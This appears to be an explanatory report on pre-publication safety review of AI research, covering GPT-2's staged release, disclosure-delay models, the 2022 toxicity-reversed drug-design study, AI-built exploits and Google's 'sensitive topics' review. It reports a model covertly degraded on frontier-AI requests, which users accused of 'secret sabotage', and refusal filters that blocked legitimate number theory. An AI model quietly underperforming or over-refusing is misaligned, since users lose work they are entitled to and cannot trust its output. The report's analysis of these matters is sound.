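# Safety review of AI research before publication, and the risk that it becomes a tool of suppression

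## What is a safety review before publication, and who can hold back an AI paper?

Pre-publication review is a check of research by someone other than its authors that can delay, change, restrict or stop the publication. In a safety review, the reviewers judge whether someone could use the paper, code or dataset to hurt people and, if so, what should happen to it. Biologists and computer security researchers have long had procedures for such cases. AI researchers took up the question seriously only around 2018, and they still disagree about who should do the review and how binding the decision should be.

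In ordinary peer review, other specialists judge whether the work is sound and new, not whether it is safe to publish. A paper can do very well in peer review and still be dangerous, because a harmful method is more dangerous if it works. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, therefore treats judging risk as a separate task for different experts.

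Companies also test AI models for safety before releasing them. In principle this differs from pre-publication review, which checks the knowledge in a paper rather than a system that people will use. In AI the two overlap, because a paper often comes with code and a trained model that anyone can run. They overlapped in the case that started the public argument in 2019, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but kept back the full model.

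Much AI research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for good or harm. Partnership on AI gives the example of video manipulation, where the technique that swaps faces for film effects also produces fake sexual images of people without their consent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes AI as a whole as dual-use, because the same systems and know-how can serve either purpose.

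An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages. The hazard was slight because the attack affected no system in actual use, but if banks had relied on HAWK, an accurate description of the attack would have helped forgers. Even an author's honest list of possible misuses can be an information hazard. Partnership on AI worries that such a list could become a roadmap for misuse, and suggests that reviewers see the full list and the public see only an edited version.

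### Two errors, and a abuse of the power to make them

In this report, a missed danger is when a reviewer lets through research that then enables serious harm. A wrongful block is when a reviewer stops or delays research whose release would have done more good than harm, whatever the reviewer's motive. If a reviewer becomes more cautious without becoming more skilled, they will miss fewer dangers but wrongly block more research, so reducing both errors requires better judgement.

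Wrongly blocking a paper is also harder to notice than wrongly publishing one. Investigators have some chance of tracing a technique used in a crime back to the paper that published it, but if a reviewer stops a paper that would have helped defenders, they never learn what they lacked, and the author may be the only person in a position to complain.

Suppression means blocking or altering research to serve the interests of the reviewer or whoever the reviewer works for, with safety as a pretext. Suppose a company holds back a study of how its chatbot leaks private data. If its reviewers sincerely but mistakenly think the study would help criminals more than users, the block is an honest mistake, and better evidence could change their minds. If they are actually worried about losing customers and cite criminals as a pretext, the block is suppression, and such evidence won't sway them. A company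 that buried a truly dangerous paper for purely commercial reasons would also be suppressing research, even though publication would have done harm.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a laboratory is withholding work for safety or for competitive advantage, because companies already withhold code and data to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy whose real purpose is competitive advantage, and they asked anyone who restricts openness to give reasons in public. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, had the same worry about laboratories that keep advances to themselves.

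### Who can hold a paper back

Seven parties have some power over whether AI research reaches the public. They can delay it, cut parts out, restrict it to chosen readers, or block it, though few can do all four.

| Who | When they act | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Any time before release | Delay, cut, restrict, never publish | Others may find and publish the same result |
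| Employer | From the choice of project to the final draft | Delay, cut, restrict, refuse | Staff can leave or speak out |
| Funder | Mostly before the work begins | Refuse money, attach conditions to it | Other sources of money |
| Conference or journal | After submission | Delay, ask for cuts or restrictions, refuse | Authors can publish elsewhere |
| Preprint server | At posting | Delay, refuse | Any other website will do |
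| Government | Any time | Delay, restrict or refuse, sometimes with legal force | Free-speech law, national borders |
| Provider of the AI model used | During the research | Refuse or weaken help, end access | Rival models, and models that anyone can download |

The first person who can hold back a paper is its author, though this is not strictly review because nobody else does the checking. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can plant posts that AI search engines will then cite, openly explains such a decision. The researchers published their measurements because, they argued, manipulators could already buy the know-how while defenders lacked the numbers. They withheld their templates for generating such posts. Few papers are as explicit. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that hack computers and found that 57% acknowledged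 dual use, while only 15% reported countermeasures. It also found that 43% released no code but did not give security as the reason, so some of those authors may have been cautious and others may simply have lacked the time.

Employers can hold back a paper at more points than anyone else, because they see the work at every stage. Google said in 2019, in a statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it. It said it weighs the scale of the benefit against the downside, and considers how unusual the work is and what could reduce the risk. Companies rarely publish details of these reviews, so Partnership on AI raised the idea that papers should disclose any corporate edits. Before Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, it had academic experts validate the findings and shared them with the US government and industry partners, according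 to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Security researchers use the term coordinated disclosure for the general practice of first telling those who can fix a weakness, then publishing after an agreed time.

A funder can shape research without reading a draft or withholding any money. Partnership on AI notes that researchers may avoid drawing attention to the risks of their own work for fear of losing grants. Preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, matter mainly because they let researchers bypass everyone else who could hold back a paper. A conference may spend months reviewing a paper that is already online.

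Conferences and journals still have leverage over authors, since jobs and grants depend on acceptance. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejected four papers on ethical grounds (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Submission checklists are a lighter tool. Authors filling in the one reproduced in *ARA* (2026) are asked to describe their safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models, but can answer that the question does not apply.

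Governments can also use the law to hold back research, though they do not always need to. On the codebreaking dispute of December 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says that the US National Security Agency had imposed a shutdown of AI cryptography research on the laboratories, while *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a report that the agency had asked for a pause.

The newest party that can hold back AI research is the provider of the AI model, which can obstruct the work that would lead to a paper but has no control over a finished manuscript. Anthropic's published policy allows the company to block outputs and to throttle, suspend or end a customer's access, and offers looser safeguards to some vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company went further in June 2026 with its new model, Claude Fable 5. The model's technical documentation,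 quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, disclosed measures that limited its effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as the design of training infrastructure. The limits worked covertly, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, but The Next Web (2026) points out that they stayed in place.

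The secrecy mattered because a researcher who unknowingly gets worse answers from a model may conclude that the idea was bad, while one rejected by a conference at least knows about the rejection. Open refusals have a different problem, which is that they can be too broad. Since 8 December 2026, Claude has refused to help any customer with new ways to break widely used encryption, and *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026) reports that the filters could also stop legitimate work in number theory.

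### How the question reached AI

Brundage and colleagues wrote their 2018 report after a workshop at Oxford that brought together specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. They noted that AI researchers published almost everything, often with code, and asked whether to delay or withhold some findings. Computer security offered a precedent, since researchers there hold back an attack until developers have had a chance to fix the flaw. They proposed studying pre-publication risk assessment, but also asked whether it would be premature. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, because well-resourced attackers can steal it.

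In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in November. OpenAI called this staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between versions were meant to give time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

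CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recounts that many machine learning researchers were annoyed by what they saw as a publicity stunt that also made the work harder to verify. It says people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers.

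By November OpenAI had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the full model was only slightly more credible. Outside partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak support for the delay, since the same would be true if GPT-2 had been harmless all along. The staged release did produce studies that a single release might not have waited for. We don't know whether it prevented any harm, and OpenAI conceded that motivated actors could build such a model without its help.

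*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner in March 2019 at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs, including a system for finding software flaws. One lesson was that refusal might only delay similar work by a few months or years, so a panel should plan how defenders will use that time. Twenty researchers then answered a short survey. Significant groups favored each of three approaches: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted circles. But the researchers agreed that any restrictions should follow common rules across the field.

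In a larger survey that autumn, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the other leading machine learning conference, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. When asked whether research institutions should practice pre-publication review, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The questionnaire defined review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication for work with some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect decisions, such as leaving out parts of the research. Someone could support review in this sense and still oppose an outside board with a veto.

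Other answers in the survey fit this reading. About 84% of respondents thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated scientific associations above 2, while those working in the United States rated the US military 0.73. Respondents were more likely to be academics than those who did not reply, and their work was cited less. They answered in September and October 2019, before GPT-2's staged release was complete, so the figures record opinion at the start of the debate.

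In May 2021 Partnership on AI turned two years of such discussions into six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers: the contribution and motivation, the possible consequences, and the computing power used.
2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier, when a project can still change course.
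4. Research leaders should commend people who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how seriously a paper engages with its consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

The last two are separate because authors would soon learn to describe fewer risks if reviewers used those descriptions to reject their papers. Peer reviewers were to reward a frank account of the risks, while a mixed panel of experts was to judge the danger on wider evidence and look for ways to publish at least part of the work. The white paper acknowledged that its proposals could cause harm, including box-ticking and a false sense of security.

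Those recommendations centered on the moment of publication, but some proposals from 2026 would apply controls much earlier, because AI systems now do part of the research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, particularly biological ones. It proposes structured access, in which only approved users can get sensitive methods, data or models, under set conditions. Researchers would reach AI systems doing sensitive work only through monitored cloud services, after identity checks. Whoever ran those services could deny a researcher access before there was a paper to review.

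## How much harm can holding back a paper prevent?

Holding back a paper prevents the most harm when attackers could use the method but would not have found it themselves, and when defenders could do little with it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out these conditions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and ask how well AI research meets them. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not what a paper adds to science or the economy. Those benefits could justify publishing a paper that helps attackers more than defenders, so finding a paper dangerous by their analysis is not enough to show that anyone should block it.

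### When publication favors attackers

An attacker who already has a method gains nothing from reading about it. Some attackers can discover it themselves, and others get it from fellow attackers. For example, a government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could build a text generator without help. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a paper's risk by its most capable readers, because many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

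Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Publication most helps those in what the two authors call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to invent it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. Ready-made code helps amateurs, while a skilled group could write the code itself and gains more from the idea. A reviewer worried about amateurs can therefore ask the researchers to leave out the code, but this does little against a well-funded state.

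Defenders gain from publication if they didn't know about the problem, a fix exists, and they can distribute it cheaply. Software flaws often meet all three conditions, since programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

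After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many AI researchers used ideas from software security to argue for openness. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software are often only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several months. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to fix. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognize each other by voice, a habit that no software update can change. A detector might catch the fake, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Large technology companies often have to build the defenses, but their own researchers might have had the same insight anyway, so publication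 may help them less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Their examples are mostly fake text and fake voices, and the argument is weaker for some of the AI research that worries people now. When an AI system finds a flaw in a web browser, a patch can fix it like any other software flaw. The norms of software security therefore apply directly, whether or not they also suit voice cloning.

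Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five laboratories each publish because the other four would, the method becomes public even if all five would have preferred to withhold it. This is good advice for writing a rule that binds everyone, but a reviewer who can stop only one paper still needs to know how soon others will find the result, because that limits what a delay can achieve.

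### What a delay buys

Suppose a research team finds a weakness that defenders need D months to fix. Someone else will find it after R months, and reviewers hold the team's paper for T months. Exposure is the number of months in which attackers know about the weakness but defenders have not fixed it.

If the team publishes immediately, attackers and defenders start together and exposure lasts D months. If the team instead tells defenders privately right away, they can start while attackers must wait for publication (T) or rediscovery (R), whichever comes first. Exposure is then max(0, D − min(T, R)) months. If the team holds the paper and tells nobody, defenders start only when the weakness becomes public, so exposure still lasts D months but begins later.

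With D = 12, R = 9 and T = 18, exposure lasts 12 months if the paper is published immediately, 3 months if it is held with a private warning, and 12 months if it is held without one. The whole reduction comes from the warning. The last 9 months of the hold have no effect, because the weakness is already public by month 9.

The model assumes that:

- whoever rediscovers the weakness makes it public
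- the private warning does not leak
- attackers can use the weakness as soon as they know about it
- defenders work as fast in private as they would under public pressure
- D includes the time that users take to install the fix
- every month of exposure does equal harm.

The first assumption matters a lot. If a criminal rediscovers the weakness in month 9 and keeps quiet, defenders who have had no warning learn of it only from the paper in month 18 and finish the fix in month 30. Exposure then lasts 21 months, 9 more than if the team had published on the first day.

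| What the team does | Exposure if R = 9 | Exposure if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 12 months | 12 months |
| Warns defenders and holds the paper for 18 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Warns nobody, and the rediscoverer publishes | 12 months, from month 9 | 12 months, from month 1 |
| Warns nobody, and the rediscoverer attacks in secret | 21 months | 29 months |

The last assumption understates how useful review is. One group that finds a weakness and keeps it secret can do less damage than the thousands of people who might read a paper, so a weakness usually does less harm in a month before publication than in a month after.

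If no fix exists, D is infinite and a private warning cannot shorten the exposure. Delaying publication then only postpones the harm, by 9 months in the example. Over five years, attackers would have 51 months to use the weakness instead of 60. Holding the paper back much longer would help only if rediscovery also took much longer. The case for lasting secrecy is therefore strongest for a method that nobody can defend against and few people could find, such as a way to make a dangerous virus more contagious.

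### How soon others find the same thing

We have decent figures for D and R in software. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from a program that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within four months is about 2%, so a private warning protects users almost completely.

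AI has probably made that estimate obsolete. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reports that Linux kernel developers now hear of the same flaw from different groups within days, before they can merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions rather than measurements, and they leave out attackers, who don't report what they find, so nobody knows how fast attackers rediscover flaws. But Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

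Some research results are not much harder to rediscover than a software flaw, though one would expect them to be. In March 2026 Google researchers announced more efficient circuits with which a future quantum computer could break a common kind of encryption. They withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that the circuits existed without revealing them. Craig Gidney, who designed the circuits, explains that this would give defenders what they needed for planning without giving attackers the details. The team didn't expect the secret to last the year, and it lasted about two months. According to an announcement quoted by Karetnikov (2026), in *PQC*, André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria read Google's earlier papers and "put two and two together". His circuits were slightly better than Google's on one measure of efficiency. Knowing that a solution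 existed may have helped him, and if so, Google's announcement shortened R.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, which suggests that a laboratory cannot assume it is the only one to know of such a weakness. A long hold on this kind of work makes sense only if defenders are already using the time to protect affected systems.

### The drug-discovery study of 2022

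A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins describes a well-known case of an AI method with clear potential for harm. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak about how people could misuse its technology. The company's researchers had never thought about misuse before.

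The company had a program that proposes new molecules and normally marks down any it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

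The published article withholds details of the approach that its peer reviewers could see. According to Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers then removed more details than the authors already had. Publication took five months.

These cuts probably kept little from attackers. The company's program resembled open-source software, and the paper could not give its warning without stating the central idea, which fits in a sentence. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make the substance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice, and that regulation might be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons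 an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough such agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, takes the danger more seriously, but says the study showed only how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, not whether the molecules were toxic.

The cuts also did little harm to defenders, because the warning was useful without the method. The researchers briefed the White House science office, and Ekins received invitations from arms-control bodies and a call from the FBI. They also proposed waiting lists and controlled interfaces for such programs. We can't know whether withholding the details ever stopped anyone, and Ekins later asked whether the paper should have been published at all. But if it removed even a small chance of a chemical attack, it was worth the five months.

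### When an AI agent can carry out the method

Leaving out details protects people only if readers can't fill them in. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers can release, from a bare idea through pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data and trained models to source code and a finished product. The less they release, the more skill a reader needs to use it. Hagendorff expected "deskilling", in which ready-made tools gradually let less skilled people misuse research. AI agents, which can read a paper, write code and run experiments, could speed this up considerably.

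Tests of whether agents can reproduce papers give mixed results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine learning papers, against 41% for people. In one test from 2026, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. In another, the best agents completed 20 of 97 scientific workflows. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave agents an hour and one graphics processor per task, and even the best had plenty of room for improvement. The agents did worse on recent papers and on papers that apply AI to other sciences. But almost all the agents in these tests ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the scores understate what agents could do by late 2026. An attacker who can retry many times also doesn't need a high success rate.

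In computer security, AI has already made it much easier to turn a published fix into an attack. Security updates have always given attackers a clue, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one, but working out an attack from the difference used to take an expert weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 21 recent fixes for Windows, and the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced eight complete attacks at about $2,000 each. They conclude that someone with no special expertise could turn a month's updates into attacks in an afternoon. They tested only this step, and real attackers would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

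This undermines the delay model's assumption that a fix ends the danger. A published fix can reveal the weakness to attackers before many users have installed it. Bagnall sees this as a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if secrecy no longer works, so that everyone can patch at the same time.

Real attacks have not yet sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record. The median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Either defenders have kept pace so far or attackers do not yet use these systems at scale, and we can't tell which from the records.

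In biology and chemistry, the need for hands-on skill has been an important safeguard. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which ordinary chatbots added only slightly to the biological risk from internet search, but warns that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories could let untrained people get around this barrier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the danger to the combination of abilities. A system that searches the literature, designs candidates, plans experiments and troubleshoots failures removes several obstacles at once, even if each ability looks harmless on its own.

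Agents therefore affect the case for review in two opposite ways. They let less skilled people use a published method, so more attackers would benefit from a dangerous paper. They also help people discover the method without the paper, so a hold protects for less time. Agents may also shorten D. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 the makers of the Chrome browser fixed flaws in a median of 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system with the find, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports overall. But when companies sent AI-found flaws in bulk to outside volunteer maintainers, most of the flaws remained unfixed. If D is four months and R is a few days, even an immediate warning leaves nearly four months of exposure.

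### Do papers still matter when models are this capable?

One could object that if an AI model can find a method unaided, withholding the paper stops only people who lack the model, so society should control access to models instead. The duplicate reports to Linux and Samba support this objection, as does AI's progress in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that models went from olympiad problems in 2025 to research-level proofs in 2026.

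However, controlling models also only delays harm. Lbath and colleagues compare Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, with GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's own comparison it built complete browser attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models lag by about eight months. If a restricted model can find a weakness unaided, a downloadable one will probably find it within a year, whether or not anyone publishes a paper. With D = 12 and R = 8, a private warning still reduces exposure from 12 months to 4.

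Models also gain a lot from published information, which the objection doesn't take into account. Xiao and colleagues' agents started from a published fix, which showed them where to look. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) had language models write attacks on web software from public descriptions of flaws, and found that "Even minimal public disclosure enables exploitation". Published papers also become training data. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* suggests that agents struggle with recent papers partly because the models saw less about them in training. If so, publishing a dangerous method also teaches it to later models, including ones that anyone can download.

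The objection that a model could reconstruct a withheld result is strong for software flaws and much of mathematics, where a model can search for an answer and check it by computer. It is weaker where a paper reports measurements from months of laboratory work, because a model can't obtain those by reasoning alone. Reviewers can partly test a particular paper by giving a downloadable model the abstract, in a secure setting, and seeing whether it reconstructs the part they want to withhold. If it does, withholding that part would prevent very little harm.

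## How does a safety review become a means of suppression?

A safety review can become a means of suppression when reviewers can refuse a paper for almost any reason and nobody can check the reason they give. The same conditions produce honest mistakes, so outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal was suppression or a mistake.

### How a review goes wrong

Vague criteria give reviewers the most room to suppress research. A rule against "harmful" research can cover almost anything a reviewer dislikes, whereas a rule against publishing attack code for unpatched software leaves little to argue about. Even the usual standards of peer review are loose enough to abuse. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, point out that a reviewer can exaggerate flaws to justify rejecting unwelcome findings. They cite an experiment on ethics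 boards, the committees that approve research on people. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals to study discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but applied them inconsistently, so nobody could have found the bias by reading a single rejection letter.

Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. At a company, they often work for the executives whose products a paper criticizes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares technology companies with asbestos makers, which were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, and with ExxonMobil, which made accurate climate projections in the late 1970s. Those companies kept their findings to themselves. Even without hiding any one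 alarming discovery, a company can mislead people if its reviewers approve favorable studies more readily than unfavorable ones. The published record will then make its products look better than they are, even if every paper is true.

A reviewer with no stake in the product still has a career to protect. If they approve a paper and a criminal uses it, they may get the blame. If they refuse a useful paper, usually only the author complains. Suppose a reviewer thinks a paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that would lose them their job, and that losing the job would be 1,000 times as bad as dealing with an angry author. Approval and refusal are then equally bad for the reviewer, and a slightly more fearful reviewer will refuse. This calculation leaves out the paper's value to everyone else. If the reviewer cites safety only to protect themselves, the refusal is suppression, even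 if they sincerely think they are being careful.

Strict rules usually have exceptions, and large organizations are better placed to get them. A big company can pay lawyers to spend months negotiating access to restricted methods, but a doctoral student can't. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, for example by writing rules that only established companies can afford to follow. In 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work. These warnings don't prove Sacks right, because a company that sincerely feared AI might ask for the same rules as one that wanted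 to burden its rivals. A rule that costs newcomers a lot and barely reduces the danger would be better evidence of capture.

Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. Authors can't point out a conflict of interest if they don't know who objected to their paper, and they can't answer objections they haven't seen. Explaining a danger can itself create an information hazard, but that is seldom a reason to withhold the explanation from the authors, who already know the method.

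Researchers sometimes drop a topic before anyone reviews it, which leaves no refusal to examine. In a survey of US college and university faculty that Clark and colleagues cite, 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The survey covered faculty in general, so we can't tell from it how common this is in AI.

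A company can also prevent awkward findings by discouraging its staff from collecting the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations that four Meta employees made to the US Congress. The employees said that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used virtual reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors, though deleting such data can also protect the company by removing evidence against it.

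### Suppression without bad faith

Clark and colleagues argue that scientists do much of the censoring of research, mostly to protect their own reputations, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. A mentor who warns a student off a topic that could ruin a career may be acting out of kindness. The paper's main evidence is a set of 486 American cases from 2000 to 2023 in which people targeted scholars for their teaching or research. In 64 of these, scholars targeted their peers' research, and nearly all of the 64 involved concerns about harm.

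Clark and colleagues define censorship more broadly than suppression, as any action aimed at keeping a scientific idea from an audience for reasons other than low quality. A reviewer who blocks publication of a recipe for a virus out of sincere concern for safety would therefore be a censor. They accept that such decisions may be reasonable when the danger is extreme and demonstrable, as with nuclear war or pandemics. They object more to journals that refuse sound work because of possible, unspecified harms. *Nature Human Behaviour*, for example, announced that it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups.

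This evidence warrants caution. The 486 cases come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech and employs three of the paper's authors. Many of the disputes were about race or sex, where people feared prejudice rather than an attack with a new weapon. Someone who wants to punish a rival can also cite harm as easily as someone who is really worried about it.

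Still, Clark and colleagues cite some evidence that people overestimate the harmful results of research and underestimate the helpful ones. If AI safety reviewers do the same, even honest reviewers will wrongly block some papers. Managers can also exploit honest reviewers by sending every paper that criticizes the company's products to the most cautious ones and giving other papers only a quick check. The critical papers will then do worse even though each reviewer is sincere.

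### Google's "sensitive topics"

AI companies have at least three motives for holding back research, and each would lead them to hold back different things.

| Motive | What the company would hold back | What would persuade it to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Methods that rivals could copy, even if the results are flattering | Rivals already have the method |
| Reputation | Embarrassing results, even if nobody could copy or misuse them | Softer wording, or leaving out the company's name |
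| Safety | Methods that help attackers, whoever makes the product under attack | A fix, or a version without the dangerous details |

In 2020 Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its normal checks on papers. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation, describes internal web pages where Google told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing such a topic. The list had dozens of entries, including China, the oil industry, religion, home security, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. All of these could cause trouble for Google, but they have no obvious physical danger in common. The company told staff that even seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

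Reuters found three papers that authors had softened after requests from inside Google. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published version said instead that these systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed every reference to Google products. In another paper, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

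The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*, Google's legal department had changed the text. Lawyers have an ordinary reason to stop computer scientists from making legal claims against their own employer. But the published paper still showed attackers that they could extract private data from a model, and it no longer discussed the legal rights of the people whose data could be extracted. A safety reviewer would have worried about helping attackers, so the edit looks like protection against lawsuits.

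Google declined to comment to Reuters. Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, said that blocking suitable research on grounds other than high-quality peer review was "a serious problem of censorship". By February 2021 both women had lost their jobs. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that managers told a staff meeting that month that they were testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing".

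### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Gebru lost her job in a dispute over the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft argued that large language models use a lot of energy and learn abusive language from datasets too large for anyone to check. It also argued that the models draw effort away from other research and can fool people because they write so fluently. Reuters couldn't establish whether the draft went through the sensitive topics review.

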